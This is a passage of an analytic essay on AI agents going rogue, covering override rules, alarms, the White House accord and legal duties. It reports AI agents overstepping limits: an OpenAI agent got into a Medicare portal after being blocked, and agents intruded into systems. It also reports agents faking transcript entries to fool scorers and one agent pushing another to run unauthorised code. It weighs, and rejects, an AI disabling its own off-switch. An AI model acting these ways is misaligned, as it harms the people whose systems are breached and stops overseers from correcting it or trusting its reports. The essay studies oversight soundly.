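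| 25 July | OpenAI | It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

This timeline relies on OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and its response. The account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable.

Staff saw a warning more than six weeks before the intrusion, and others decided against stopping a test two weeks before it. As far as anyone has reported, no law, contract or board order prevented them from stopping the test. An exception that let staff override rogue systems would therefore have changed nothing. Staff needed to recognise what they were seeing and know who should decide.

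OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that on-call staff may end the experiment themselves for the most severe alerts. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is still clarifying who may make decisions such as ending a test or isolating a system. It also says its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion, though it now knows what to look for.

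### The Medicare portal

Nobody could have intervened in the Australian case, because nobody noticed what the agent was doing. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after the portal had blocked its access to some of the information it sought. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

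Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

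The Australian government heard about the breach of its health portal 83 days after it happened. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's delay but also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A right to stop the agent would have been useless to Services Australia, which had no control over the agent and didn't know it was there. A duty on OpenAI to report quickly would have helped more, because the agency could at least have closed the portal.

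It was also hard to tell afterwards which of the agent's acts were improper. Marles said in September that contacts with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those three organisations.

### The White House accord

Several such incidents preceded the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control:

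1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. Its controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways.
2. The company empowers an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
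4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

None of these terms expressly gives anyone the power to stop a system. The internal team comes closest, and a company could read "empower" to include shutting a model down. A board committee could presumably also insist on a shutdown. But the auditor only assesses, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

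The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law later. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

Even a fully enforceable version of the accord might not have prevented the July intrusion. The on-call staff who looked at the alert on 27 June were the people who most needed a clear power to stop the agent and a clear duty to use it. A board committee that waits for reports would probably have heard about the alert too late. The accord covers companies that develop and deploy advanced models, so it would also do little for an employee of a frame maker that only buys such a system.

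### What an alarm proves

A rule that binds people unless the AI is rogue needs a standard of proof, which sets how sure someone must be before intervening. Even the usual standard in civil courts, that a claim is more likely true than not, would make the exception nearly useless.

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is rogue. An alarm catches 90% of the rogue decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The results over 100,000 decisions are as follows.

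| | Rogue | Not rogue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| All decisions | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

When the alarm sounds, the chance that the decision is rogue is 90 in 1,089, or 8.3%. That is about 83 times the chance before the alarm, but a clerk who needed a chance above 50% to override would still have to carry out the decision. Staff would therefore have to carry out all 90 rogue decisions that the alarm caught.

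Improving the alarm would help only if its false alarm rate fell from 1% to about 0.09%, at which point a decision that set it off would be as likely as not to be rogue. The standard would also work if about one decision in 91 were rogue, but a company shouldn't let a system that bad make binding decisions.

A second check is more promising. If another alarm were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would sound for 81 rogue decisions and about ten others. The chance of rogue behaviour when both sounded would therefore be 89%. But the two alarms must not depend on the same records, because a false entry would then mislead both. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts they examined. However, the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

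Nobody knows the rate of rogue decisions in business. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That count can't give a rate without the number of decisions that went normally.

### Suspicion, a halt or an unconditional veto

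American police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) requires specific facts, not just a hunch. Delaware's draft law sets a similar test for when a state official may suspend an AI company. An alarm is a specific fact, and an 8.3% chance of serious wrongdoing might well be enough, although courts have not defined reasonable suspicion as a percentage.

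If staff may block a decision on reasonable suspicion, and they block every flagged one, they stop 90 rogue decisions and 999 others. For simplicity, this example treats every decision that isn't rogue as sound. If a rogue decision costs $1 million and the loss of a sound one costs $20,000, the company avoids $90 million of damage and gives up about $20 million, for a net gain of about $70 million, whereas it would gain nothing under the more-likely-than-not standard.

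A temporary halt pending review is cheaper. Staff hold each flagged decision, and a reviewer releases or cancels it within a set time. If the delay costs $2,000 for each sound decision, the total is about $2 million, and the company comes out $88 million ahead provided the reviewers recognise every rogue decision. The halt is better than blocking outright as long as reviewers recognise at least about 80% of the rogue decisions and release all the other flagged decisions. It is also easier for the clerk, who needs only to say that something looks wrong.

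OpenAI's new procedure resembles this, except that the activity may continue for up to half an hour while staff investigate. If a system could do serious damage in that time, the company should pause it before investigating. If the reviewer doesn't answer, a flagged payment should stay on hold unless delay would cause serious harm, as it does when thieves are emptying accounts.

An unconditional veto, which needs no alarm or stated reason, might let people catch the ten rogue decisions that the alarm missed and save $10 million. But vetoing 500 of the 98,901 sound decisions that the alarm did not flag, about one in 200, would cancel that gain. Rogue behaviour alone is therefore a rather weak reason for an unconditional veto. Ordinary mistakes may be a better reason because they are far more common. A purchasing system that errs in 5% of its decisions makes 50 mistakes for every rogue decision,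 and the exception for rogue AI would not let people correct any of those mistakes.

### For and against a rule that binds people unless the AI is rogue

The rule is attractive mainly because it would let other businesses rely on AI decisions. A steel mill that starts cutting tubing for the frame maker doesn't want a manager to cancel the order on a whim. The rule would also make it harder for an officer to redirect the order to a brother-in-law, or for warehouse managers to keep idle workers in their own area.

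However, contract law already gives the mill most of the protection it needs. Once the frame maker has accepted the deal, the company owes damages if an officer cancels it. A rogue exception might make the mill less secure, because the mill can't see inside the purchasing system and a company that regrets a deal could claim that its AI was rogue. A well-drafted exception would apply only inside the company and protect outsiders who had no reason to be suspicious.

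The exception also deals poorly with self-interest. An officer who wants to help a brother-in-law can claim to see an 8.3% chance that the system has gone rogue, and that claim is hard to disprove. A simpler rule would forbid people to intervene where they have a personal stake and require a written reason from everyone else.

The exception adds little in an ordinary company when the system acts outside its scope. A clerk who knows about the $100,000 limit must already refuse to pay $250,000. The exception matters mostly when someone suspects a breach but can't yet prove it, and a strict standard of proof would forbid action in those cases.

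The rule would probably also make staff more hesitant to intervene, because they could do so only by declaring the system rogue, and on these figures that accusation would be wrong 11 times out of 12. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test in June even though stopping it required no accusation.

Supporters could replace the judgment with fixed triggers. An order above the limit, a login to a system not on an approved list, or any action after an instruction to stop would suspend the AI's authority until a person restored it. This is much better because a clerk would only need to check a fact. But the company has to think of the triggers beforehand, and OpenAI, for example, had not expected its agents to use an internal service to exchange messages. Fixed triggers therefore work best alongside a right to halt a decision on suspicion.

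### Breaking a board order or a contract to stop a rogue system

An officer may also need to stop a rogue system when a board order or a contract forbids it. Imagine that the frame maker's board has told officers not to switch off the purchasing system during the spring rush. On a Saturday night, the chief operating officer discovers that the system is inside a rival's computers, copying price lists, and no director answers the phone.

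An officer may stop an AI agent's known break-in, because the board cannot lawfully order anyone to let it continue. The Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in *Massey Energy* (2011), where shareholders accused a mining company of putting profit before safety law.

The officer needs a different justification if the system is breaking only the company's own rules, for instance by placing orders through another department's account. As in an emergency, the officer can argue that the board did not foresee the case. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) let an agent who could not reach the principal in an unforeseen situation do what they reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss. This argument is strong on a Saturday night when no director can be reached. It fails if the board considered rogue behaviour and still forbade a shutdown,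 or if a director answers the phone and refuses.

A single alarm is much weaker grounds for disobeying the board, since 11 out of 12 such alarms are false. The officer should take the mildest step that prevents the harm, such as holding one payment, and keep trying to reach a director.

Whether the officer has a duty to stop the system depends on what they know. An officer who knows about the break-in and has a stop control but doesn't use it until Monday could be liable for bad faith under the duty of oversight. An officer who only suspects a break-in should investigate and tell the board, and one without access to the controls should tell someone who has access. The law probably never requires an officer to shut a system down because of one unconfirmed alarm.

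Breaking a contract is usually easier than disobeying the board, because the company can pay for the breach. Suppose the frame maker has promised the software's supplier to keep the system running until June, and stopping it early would cost $50,000 in damages. If a rogue decision would cost the company $1 million, an 8.3% chance of one means an expected loss of about $83,000, so stopping is worth the $50,000. If it would cost $500,000, the expected loss is about $41,000, and the officer should look for a cheaper response. The officer should also count harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face.

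Delaware courts generally don't make officers pay personally for causing their own company to break a contract, provided they acted in good faith and within their role. A court would be very unlikely to enforce a promise to keep software running while it carries out criminal acts. When it signs the contract, the company can avoid most of the uncertainty by reserving a right to suspend the system on reasonable suspicion.

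### When the person is the rogue

People also act outside their authority. The frame maker's chief executive might tell the purchasing system to pay $90,000 to a sham supplier that he owns. If a clerk ought to refuse, perhaps the system should too, and perhaps it should stop the chief executive from switching it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, puts the argument for resistance in mathematical form. It models a robot that can either let a person switch it off or disable the switch. If the robot is uncertain what the person wants and the person chooses rationally, the robot serves the person's interests better by leaving the switch working. That advantage can disappear if the person chooses badly.

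In a simplified example, a system estimates a 60% chance that a payment will gain the company $10,000 and a 40% chance that it will lose $10,000. If the system acts alone, the company gains $2,000 on average. If it lets a person decide, the average gain is $3,000 when the person judges correctly 70% of the time, but only $1,500 when the person is right 55% of the time. On these figures, the system should defer only to someone who is right more than 60% of the time. A system that rated the chief executive below that level would have a reason to disable his switch.

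But the system's estimates may be wrong, and a faulty system is likely to misjudge its own reliability too. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve people better than one that always obeys, but that it may lose this advantage if it has the wrong model of what people value.

The alarm calculation also applies when the system locks out people it suspects of fraud. If one instruction in 1,000 is fraudulent and the system detects fraud as accurately as the alarm detects rogue decisions, 11 of every 12 people it locks out will be honest. Criminals could exploit these lockouts by persuading the payments company's system that the company's officers are the thieves. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. One agent paused before running unauthorised code,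 and another then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

The company can get most of the benefit by letting the system refuse instructions. The system can decline to pay the sham supplier and report the instruction to the board, as an honest clerk would, while the chief executive can still switch it off. The system can also check whether a person is entitled to give an instruction. Ignoring someone with no authority, such as a hacker in a ship's control centre, isn't rogue behaviour.

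This leaves the case of a rogue person with nobody above them. If the owner of a battery company tells its AI manager to ship batteries that overheat, the agent can refuse and perhaps alert the authorities. The owner can then switch it off and ship the batteries anyway. An agent that resisted being switched off would protect the customers if it was right about the batteries, but if it was wrong, or had mistaken an honest owner for a criminal, nobody could correct it. The customers are probably safer if the owner can still switch the agent off, because a court can order an owner to stop but has no way to make a resisting agent obey.
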